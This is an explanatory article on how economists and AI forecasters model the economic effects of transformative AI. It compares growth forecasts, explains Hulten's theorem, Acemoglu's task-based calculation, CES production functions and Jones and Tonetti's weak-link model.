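# How economists and AI forecasters model the economic effects of transformative AI

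## The range of forecasts and the economics behind them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI has not yet done this, so economists and AI forecasters study the possibility with models. They describe how an economy turns work, machines and ideas into output, assume or derive how much of the work AI will take over, and calculate the effects on growth, wages and employment. Forecasts published since the launch of ChatGPT put AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade at anywhere from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth as stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

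*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts, a gain in US productivity of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. The US Congressional Budget Office's forecast is close to both. It expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, according to the think tank Third Way. The investment bank Goldman Sachs and economists at the OECD expect larger gains.

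The highest growth figures come from simulations. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, obtain growth of 18 percent a year once machines do all work, and *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, yields growth of around 30 percent. Simulations can also produce low figures, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, instead asked economists and other groups what they expect.

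| Source and date | Quantity | Result | Horizon | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity | at most 0.66% in total | 10 years | prediction |
| Arnon, 2025 | level of US productivity and GDP | 1.5% higher | by 2035 | prediction |
| OECD, 2025 | labour productivity in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year extra | 10 years | prediction |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | 1.5 points a year extra | 10 years after wide adoption | prediction |
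| Karger and colleagues, 2026 | US GDP growth from all causes, economists' median | 2.5% a year | 2025–29 | prediction (survey) |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | US growth from all causes | 2.5% a year; in a second run, explosion | by 2075; around 2060 | model run |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | output of a stylised advanced economy | 18% a year | after full automation | model run |
| *GATE*, 2025 | world output | about 30% a year | gains build over roughly a decade | model run |

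The last column matters as much as the numbers because it separates predictions from model runs. A prediction is what its author thinks will happen, while a model run shows what would happen under certain settings, which its author may think unlikely. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth, for example, is a model result for an economy where capital can do everything, not a forecast. Epoch AI likewise calls GATE's outputs "conditional forecasts" and considers the numbers much less reliable than the qualitative patterns.

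The rows also measure different quantities. Some give only the extra growth due to AI, while others give total growth. Some give a total for the decade and others a yearly rate, and the two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, which is what you get by dividing Korinek's 18 percent a year by an older Acemoglu figure of 0.71 percent *per decade*. With both as yearly rates, the gap is about 250-fold, though this still compares productivity with output.

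To draw all the forecasts on one chart, the same commentary applied each growth rate to US GDP, added a 2 percent baseline where a source reported only the extra growth, and took the median of any range. This is a reasonable way to show how far apart the sources are, but some of the plotted forecasts are not ones the sources made. GATE models the world economy rather than the US economy, and full automation takes 20 years in Korinek and Suh's slower scenario, while the chart covers only 10.

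### What the spread amounts to after ten years

Growth compounds, so differences in yearly rates become much larger differences in size. At 2 percent a year an economy is 1.22 times as large after ten years. At 15 percent it is 4.0 times as large, and at 30 percent 13.8 times. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $31 trillion at the end of 2025, that means an economy of about $38 trillion, $125 trillion or $430 trillion, before inflation. (The "quadrillion-dollar" gap in the commentary's title must therefore be a sum over several years; in 2035 alone the distance from top to bottom is nearer $390 trillion.)

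A ten-year total can hide the more important distinction between a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose two economies of equal size would each grow 2 percent a year without a new technology. In the first, the technology raises productivity by a total of 10 percent over a decade and then adds nothing more. In the second, it permanently raises annual growth to 3 percent. After ten years, both economies are about 1.34 times their original size. After fifty years, the second is almost 50 percent larger than the first.

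Arnon projects mainly a level effect, in which AI raises productivity but barely changes its long-run growth rate. AI adds 0.01 percentage point to productivity growth in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable places to use AI. Productivity in 2075 is 3.7 percent higher than in the projection without AI. The lasting addition to growth is a little under 0.04 points a year, and it occurs only because the industries most exposed to AI were already growing faster and come to make up more of the economy. The long stability of US growth suggests that electricity and computers worked in much the same way. But it could also mean that each major technology arrived just as the last one faded. In that case, the 2 percent trend already includes their effects, and AI may keep growth at 2 percent rather than raise it.

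The models also differ in what they assume would happen without AI. Arnon measures AI's effects against an economy whose productivity keeps growing at its usual pace, while *GATE* leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI.

Explosive growth goes beyond a higher level or a higher rate, because the rate itself keeps rising. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is very fast but steady, so it is not explosive in this sense. In Jones and Tonetti's second run, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can do that, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being applicable. Other authors define explosive growth by a threshold. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mention annual growth of at least 30 percent, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age, as one proposed marker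 of transformative AI.

### The tools the models share

For all their distance, the forecasts rest on a small common stock of economic ideas.

Growth in **total factor productivity** (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose a bakery sells 4 percent more bread than last year, with 3 percent more equipment and 1.5 percent more hours of work. If a third of its income goes to the owners of the equipment and two-thirds to the bakers, the extra equipment accounts for 1 point of the increase (a third of 3) and the extra hours for another 1 point (two-thirds of 1.5). The remaining 2 points are TFP growth, perhaps from a better recipe or less waste. Labour productivity is output per hour, so it also rises when each baker gets more ovens.

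The difference between TFP and GDP explains part of the spread in the table, because higher TFP encourages investment, and the new capital raises output further. If capital grows in proportion to output and its owners receive a third of income, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises GDP by 1.5 percent. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent TFP gain becomes a GDP gain of between 0.93 and 1.56 percent, depending on how much firms invest. He adds that the extra GDP from a higher ratio of capital to output is not a welfare gain, since people must consume less to fund the investment.

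**A task-based model** treats output as the result of many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Firms automate a task when machines can do it at a lower cost than people. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, while a program costs $10 an hour to run and checks five. The program is half as fast, but checking an invoice costs $2 instead of $3, so the firm will switch. Jones and Tonetti use farming to show that a task can stay the same while the tools change. People first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by GPS.

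How much the economy gains when machines take over *some* tasks depends on how the tasks fit together, and here nearly everyone uses the same formula. It is called the **CES production function**, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two equally important tasks, done in amounts Y₁ and Y₂, it reads:

Y = [ ½ Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The letter σ (sigma) is the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If both amounts start at 1, output is also 1. If machines then increase the first task tenfold while people do the second as before, output rises to 4.3 with σ at 2, and it keeps rising without limit as the machines improve. With σ at 1, the borderline case in which the formula becomes a simple product of powers known as Cobb–Douglas, output rises to 3.2. With σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and Suh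 use, output rises to only 1.8, and even an infinite amount of the first task would bring it no higher than 2. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the slow tasks still left to people cap total output.

In these models, a machine and a worker are usually perfect substitutes *within* a task, since an invoice is either checked or it isn't. The low σ applies *between* tasks, because no number of checked invoices can make up for goods that nobody delivered. Firms can move a task from people to machines when wages rise, so the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole is higher than σ.

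**The labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, with settings chosen to match observed data, it begins at 66 percent. The two-task example shows how AI could move it in either direction. People and machines each do one task, and each task at first earns half of all income. With σ at 0.5, the tenfold improvement makes the machines' task so cheap that it earns only 9 percent of income, and the people doing the other task earn 91 percent. With σ at 2, people's share falls to 24 percent.

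Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. In that last case, total output is 4.3 times as large, so the workers' 24 percent share is about twice what they earned before. In a review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that if machines can also do the workers' own task, the labour share falls towards zero under almost any standard assumptions, while wages may rise or fall.

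A constant labour share and a constant growth rate are two of the best-established regularities of industrial economies. Economists call them the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in 1957. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that would end these regularities by making capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

The remaining tool concerns where better technology comes from. In the **idea production function**, the growth of technology depends on how much research goes on and on how much people have already discovered. In the form that Trammell and Korinek use:

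growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology and R the amount of research. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally below one because additional researchers partly duplicate the work of others. A positive β (beta) means that each further advance needs more research than the last. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about one-third for the US economy. At that value, once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Equivalently, a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year sustains technical progress of 1 percent a year.

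As long as R consists of people, population limits it. If AI can do research, R can grow with the stock of computers, which grows with output, which grows with technology. Whether this feedback loop leads to explosive growth depends on the exponents, and economists disagree about what their values would be once machines do the research.

### Where the timeline enters

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. None of these tools provides one by itself, and the models get theirs in different ways.

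The simplest way to model the timing of transformative AI is to assume a date. Korinek and Suh assume that the last task is automated after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in another. They took these dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years off. The model can then be used to work out how output and wages would change as automation proceeds. Because the dates are assumed, the results are not evidence about whether 5 years or 20 is more likely, or whether full automation will happen at all.

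Other forecasters assume a path for adoption. Arnon estimates the long-run gain from AI, then multiplies it by the share of suitable tasks for which firms have adopted it in a given year. The adoption curve is based on the history of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each reached the mass market, between 40 and 50 percent of workers were using it at work, and its spread slowed sharply after that. The first surveys put AI somewhat ahead of this pace, with 26.4 percent of workers using it on the job in the second half of 2024. The curve is well grounded as long as AI spreads like earlier software. There is less evidence for it if AI can install itself, and it is of little use for tasks that AI could not do at all when the curve was drawn up.

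The last group of models calculates the timeline. *GATE* calculates the year of full automation from a feedback loop. Investment buys effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it), which determines the tasks AI can do. Automating tasks raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Jones and Tonetti also derive the pace of automation inside their model, but there it depends on research rather than computing power. Research makes machines better at each task, and machines take over a task when they become the cheaper option.

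A computed date has one scientific advantage over an assumed one, which is that it has to be consistent with what the economy can afford. But it is only as good as the settings behind it. Anyone who runs GATE must guess how much effective compute full automation would take, because nobody knows that number.

The methods differ in their assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and by when, and about how the economy will respond. Acemoglu and Korinek can share most of their equations and still reach very different forecasts, because Acemoglu considers the tasks that AI could profitably take on within ten years and Korinek considers an economy with no tasks left for people. They disagree about what AI will be able to do, or at least chose to study different cases. But forecasts would still differ if everyone agreed about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose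 that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast for US growth in 2045–49 was 3.5 percent a year, one point above what they expect without that supposition; the AI experts in the same survey said 5.3 percent. Across the experts surveyed, different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI accounted for more of the disagreement than different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Part of the gap between these forecasts and 18 percent may arise because the survey supposed that AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all of them. With σ below one, an economy in which machines do nearly everything can behave very differently from one in which they do everything.

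## Adding up cost savings task by task

Most of the modest forecasts come from multiplying an estimate of the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu does this for a ten-year period. Other economists use the same method with different inputs, and some of their results are more than ten times as large as his.

### Why the savings add up

The method rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns small improvements in technology. For these, the rise in total factor productivity equals the sum of the cost savings in all tasks, with each saving weighted by the task's share of spending:

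growth in TFP = sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × cost saving)

Suppose a country spends 5 percent of its income on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper. TFP rises by 0.5 percent (0.05 × 0.10), because the country can keep the same books and still have half a percent of its resources left over for other things.

People would also respond to the lower price, for instance by ordering more detailed accounts, but the theorem ignores such responses. In a competitive economy, firms have already divided work among tasks so that moving one more hour from one task to another would gain nothing. After a slight fall in the cost of bookkeeping, moving a few hours becomes worthwhile, but the gain per hour is tiny, so the total gain is too small to matter.

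The method therefore needs no estimate of σ. Nor does it matter whether AI replaces the bookkeeper or helps her work faster, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. (For wages, the difference can matter a great deal.)

### Acemoglu's four inputs

The calculation starts with **exposure**, the share of work that AI could do or speed up. Acemoglu takes it from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of US occupations. Each rating describes how much of a task language models could perform with the help of software that developers might build on them. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if its rating is above 50 percent and weights each occupation by its total wages. By this measure, 20 percent of US work is exposed.

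Using AI will cost more than it saves in some of that work. Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) compared costs and benefits for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and found that firms would profit from it in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies this figure to all AI because he has no equivalent for language models, and he admits that doing so is "not innocuous". Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives the share of the economy where AI would be profitable, 4.6 percent.

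Acemoglu puts the saving per task at 27 percent, the average of the results of two studies. Noy and Zhang asked professionals to write press releases and short reports, and those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed a company's customer service staff as they received an AI assistant, which made them about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment because few jobs contain tasks as well defined as the one it tested, writing a web server, which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster.

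These are savings on labour, which makes up only 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed work. The whole calculation is then:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. The older figure of 0.71 percent comes from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that the draft put labour's share of costs at 0.57. This accounts for the whole difference.

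Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments all used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because there are many possible causes and no large record of correct diagnoses. An AI would have to learn by imitating doctors and would end up about as good as the average one. Acemoglu uses a statistical classifier to sort the exposed work, and 73 percent of it falls in the easy group. He assumes a saving of 7 percent on the rest, half the customer service figure, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent.

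This division between easy and hard tasks lowers Acemoglu's forecast by only 0.13 percentage points over a decade, and without it the forecast would still be below 1 percent. The shares of work that are exposed to AI and profitable to do with it matter far more. AI Frontiers nonetheless presents the division as a main reason Acemoglu and Korinek disagree, since Korinek sees difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to handle harder tasks as developers scale it up.

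### Changing one input at a time

Arnon finds twice as much exposure as Acemoglu in the same data because they treat one category of tasks differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could complete: none, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For some comparisons, they also gave the categories evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he counted tasks in the middle category as only 50 percent automatable, which did not meet his cutoff. Arnon includes these tasks and finds that 40 percent of labour income is exposed.

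Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure for profitability but assumes that the saving on labour rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. His adoption curve limits the gain by 2035 to 1.5 percent.

Aghion and Bunel change more, and put exposure at 60 percent, based on a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. This is their most debatable choice, because both task-based studies they review find less than 20 percent, and because they assume that the 60 percent, which is a share of tasks, is close to the share of GDP.

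Their criticism of the profitability figure is stronger. If 23 percent of exposed tasks are profitable at today's costs, using that number for a ten-year forecast implies that AI will not get cheaper for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues project a share of about 50 percent if computing costs fall 22 percent a year. Acemoglu replies in the published version of his paper that AI does not get cheaper in proportion to chips, because firms also pay for programming and data. He considers a share of 30 percent possible if costs fall quickly, which would raise his forecast to about 0.9 percent. His reply gives good reason to doubt the 50 percent figure but does not justify keeping the share at 23 percent.

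Aghion and Bunel also raise the saving to 40 percent. They include the programming experiment and point out that the customer service staff's gain grew with practice, from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three months.

In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. They assume a gain of 30 percent per task and, unlike Acemoglu, count all of it as higher TFP, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. Skipping his multiplication by labour's share nearly doubles the result. Instead of profitability, they use the share of firms that will have adopted AI in ten years, either 23 or 40 percent. (The 23 matches the computer vision figure only by coincidence.) They also count the benefit to other industries when, for example, legal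 or financial services become cheaper.

The table shows the effect of each choice separately. Each row except the first and last changes one of Acemoglu's inputs and keeps the other three.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Saving on labour, as in Aghion and Bunel | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Share of costs that the saving applies to, as in Filippucci and colleagues | 53.5% | 100% | 1.24% |
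| Exposure, as in Arnon | 20% | 40% | 1.33% |
| Profitable share, as in Aghion and Bunel | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Exposure, as in Aghion and Bunel | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| All of Aghion and Bunel's inputs together | – | – | 6.84% |

No single change raises the forecast above 2 percent. But the inputs are multiplied together, so a threefold increase in one and smaller increases in the others produce a tenfold difference. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, and the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable give a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

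Goldman Sachs's forecast also starts from studies of individual tasks, but the bank does not use Hulten's theorem. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), in a presentation of *Miracle or Myth*, call the bank's framework "atheoretical". The forecast adds 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 16 percent in a decade. Acemoglu's exposure figure is hard to reconcile with a gain that large. Even if firms used AI in every exposed task and capital grew in step with output, AI would have to eliminate about 85 percent of the labour cost of those tasks. Goldman Sachs's forecast is higher partly because its ten years begin only after wide adoption, so it leaves out the slow start that the other estimates include.

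### The case for a modest number

The method is appealing because researchers can measure each input, or at least look for it. Anyone who expects a much larger gain within ten years has to name the tasks that AI will take over and the savings it will bring. The method also doesn't require researchers to guess how much AI will speed up research or increase investment in more AI, because it leaves out both effects. Acemoglu omits the effect on science because he thinks AI is unlikely to produce large scientific advances within a decade.

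There are also reasons to expect smaller gains than the formula gives. Acemoglu notes that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and much of the exposed work takes place in small and medium-sized firms. Companies also have to reorganise to use new technology, which is slow and expensive. Factories gained little from electricity for about thirty years, until small motors let them power each machine separately and rearrange the floor.

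We can also estimate a rough upper limit from earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and that digital technology added 0.8 in the United States from the mid-1990s. The main question in this debate is whether AI is the same kind of technology. If it is, the highest estimates from the task method are about as much as we should expect.

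### The inputs describe early AI

The experiments behind the cost-savings estimates used AI systems that are now several generations old. The programmers worked with a version of GPT-3, and the writers with GPT-3.5. The exposure ratings are also based on what language models could do in 2023.

Later papers updated the inputs. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. The top of the range assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and can use additional software. The projection for Japan and Italy is only 0.2 to 0.8 points, partly because finance, software and professional services make up less of their economies. The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*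 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), models 65 US industries and obtains up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year.

These updates mainly change exposure and adoption, but *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the saving per task, using experiments in consulting, data analysis and management. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8 percent. Projecting this trend, the paper assumes an average productivity boost of 175 percent over the decade. It estimates a total gain of about 20 percent, thirty times Acemoglu's.

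That figure is probably much too high for the method used, because the paper treats "labor cost savings" and "productivity boost" as interchangeable, and this works only when both are small. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive does 2.75 times as much per hour, so the labour cost of each task falls by 64 percent. The same multiplication with 64 percent instead of 175 gives about 7 percent, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's result.

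Estimates can also be based on records of actual use. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's forecast with one based on Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on what people use the company's AI model, Claude, for. With the same accounting framework, the index gives 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Asia Business Daily quotes a speaker at an economics conference in January 2026 who also arrived at 1.8 points, by assuming that current models are applied to jobs across the economy. The speaker thought this might be too high, because bottlenecks slow adoption, or too low, because the models will improve. Both points seem right. Such an estimate measures the potential of existing AI, and a forecast must also account for how much of that potential firms will use and what later models will be able to do.

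Time enters the formula only through the list of tasks that AI can do and the share of them that firms will find profitable by the end of the decade. Someone who expects a fast transition can put in a much longer list, but the method provides no way to check whether that list is realistic. With Acemoglu's list, the result would be at most 10.7 percent over ten years (0.20 × 0.535), or about 1 percent a year, even if AI did all the exposed work and reduced the labour cost of that work to zero.

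### New tasks and products

Adding up cost savings on existing work also leaves out new tasks that people could not do before. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity by more than all the savings and would also raise wages. He leaves them out because he does not see AI developers working towards them. When asked where such tasks will come from, he said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet".

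Acemoglu also warns that some new tasks will raise GDP while making people worse off, such as designing addictive social media or defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. In one experiment, college students would have paid to keep using TikTok and Instagram as long as their friends did, but would also have paid to have everyone they knew, including themselves, leave the platforms. Using this study, he estimates that harmful new activities could add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. He calls the calculation very speculative, but it shows that adding new products to the forecast would not necessarily improve the outlook.

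### When the changes are large

Hulten's theorem is an approximation, and the two-task economy with σ at 0.5 shows that it can be accurate for small productivity gains and far off for large ones. Suppose machines become 5 percent more productive at their task, which accounts for half of spending. The theorem gives a rise in output of half of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent, and the exact rise is 2.4 percent. If machines instead become ten times as productive, the exact rise is 82 percent. The theorem gives 450 percent when applied to the 900 percent rise in the task's productivity, and 45 percent when applied to the 90 percent fall in its cost.

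The formula's error is negligible in Acemoglu's own forecast, because he estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy and lower costs there by about 14 percent. The error matters when people apply the formula to AI that transforms a large part of the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task model that does not depend on changes being small.

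A major source of the error is that the weights change. Work that becomes much cheaper can take up a smaller share of spending, as in the two-task economy. Filippucci and colleagues report that US computer and electronics manufacturing became about nine times as productive between 1995 and 2007, yet its share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. Each further improvement in making computers then did less for the economy as a whole.

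## Growth held back by the tasks that stay with people

Computers' shrinking share of the economy is part of the evidence for the view that even very capable AI will raise growth slowly. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computers became cheaper much faster than firms found uses for them, and most of what limits output today is work that computers do not do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer does almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

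Aghion, Jones and Jones made the same point earlier, without the data, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They find that bottlenecks can hold growth down while automation continues, but that growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. In their model, neither people nor machines get better at a task, and automation advances at an assumed pace. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, let both people and machines improve, make the pace of automation depend on research, and fit their model to US data since 1950.

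The numbers in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) have changed from draft to draft. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a new version on 23 November 2026, but the figures below are from the version of 29 March 2026 unless the text names another.

### How the weak links work

In the model, people and machines compete for each task:

amount of a task done = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

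Firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and the CES formula combines the tasks into total output. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, in line with an average of published estimates. This value makes every task essential. They call the tasks weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

When a firm automates a task, the workers who used to do it move to the tasks that people still do. Those tasks are the ones limiting output, so the extra hours there are valuable. Automation also spreads machines over more tasks, which leaves less capital for each. This explains why, in US private business between 1950 and 2023, the measured productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year while the measured productivity of capital fell by 1.0 percent a year, even though the machines did not get worse.

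The list of tasks in the model is fixed. In many growth models, new products make the economy richer, but in an economy of weak links, adding an essential task could lower output because that task could hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as better ways of doing existing tasks. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods, and say it led to many of the same predictions.

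### What infinite productivity would add

The model gives a simple answer to the question of how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed.

To find it, put the tasks into two groups, those that AI transforms and all the rest. The CES formula can then be written as a sum:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = term for the transformed tasks + term for the other tasks

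In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the share of spending that goes to those tasks. If the transformed tasks have a share s, the other tasks account for the remaining 1−s. With σ below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a term gets *smaller* as the amount of its tasks grows, and at an infinite amount it disappears. The sum then falls to 1−s times its old value. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) turns this back into output:

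new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the two-task economy described earlier, where s is one half and σ is 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 2 that output could approach but never pass.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If every task that software now does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and by 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3. These small gains are a good reason to doubt that cheap code alone would transform the economy. But the calculation counts only the work that software already does. If cheap code also lets firms automate bookkeeping or teaching, the share s should include those tasks too.

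The larger case is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in all these tasks raises GDP by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19. (The March version gives 1.18.) Hulten's theorem, applied to a 100 percent fall in the cost of the same tasks, would give a gain of 33 percent whatever the value of σ.

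The table shows the factor by which output rises for other values.

| Share of spending on the transformed tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At low values of σ, even the gain in the bottom row is modest. An economy with infinite amounts of everything except the last 5 percent would be less than four times as rich. When σ is 0.75, infinite cognitive work alone would more than triple output, and when σ is 1, the gain would be infinite however small the share. Because the results vary so much with σ, the formula is only as informative as the estimate of σ used in it.

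The 19 percent figure also appears in Jones's published essay, but for a different case. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that printed the essay, describes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That result holds if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones's more recent work. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

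The formula may also understate the gain, because it holds the amount of all other work constant, as if the people whose cognitive work AI has taken over did nothing. In the full model, they would move to the remaining tasks. If they were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, the number of workers there would double, and with σ at 0.3 the total gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Retraining half the workforce would take many years, and some would never be good electricians or nurses, so the true gain in this case probably lies between the two. Even 48 percent is a one-time gain, equal to about twenty years of growth at the usual 2 percent.

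### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting begins with a surprising result, which is that the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so at that moment it saves no money. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. TFP growth then has two parts:

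TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general gain in efficiency. Official statistics do not record it, but we can infer it from the model. Labour's measured productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, which includes the effect of workers concentrating on fewer tasks. This effect equals the **automation rate**, the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 1−σ. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent, the effect is 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points a year. Subtracting it from the 2.3 percent growth leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.

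TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, which implies that machines improved at individual tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Across the industries that Jones and Tonetti examine, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computer and electronics manufacturing.

The official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education, so the rise in university attendance over the period doesn't mean that a baseline of about zero is too low. Jones and Tonetti ask the reader to compare a graduate of 1950 with a graduate of today who has no computer. Today's graduate would probably not write a much better essay.

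These gaps are minimum estimates if firms tend to automate tasks that take more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard but struggle with those people find easy. Human walking and eyesight evolved over millions of years, whereas skill at chess was never selected for. If firms had started with tasks that took little labour, the gap could be smaller than 3 points.

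Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation mattered by estimating what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. As machines improved, their tasks would have cost less and less, and capital's share of income would have fallen from about 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, so further improvements would barely have mattered. The actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, the motor vehicle industry would have lost 57 percent of its TFP growth, retail and software 50 percent each, and computers 20 percent. These estimates assume that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them for, which seems unlikely.

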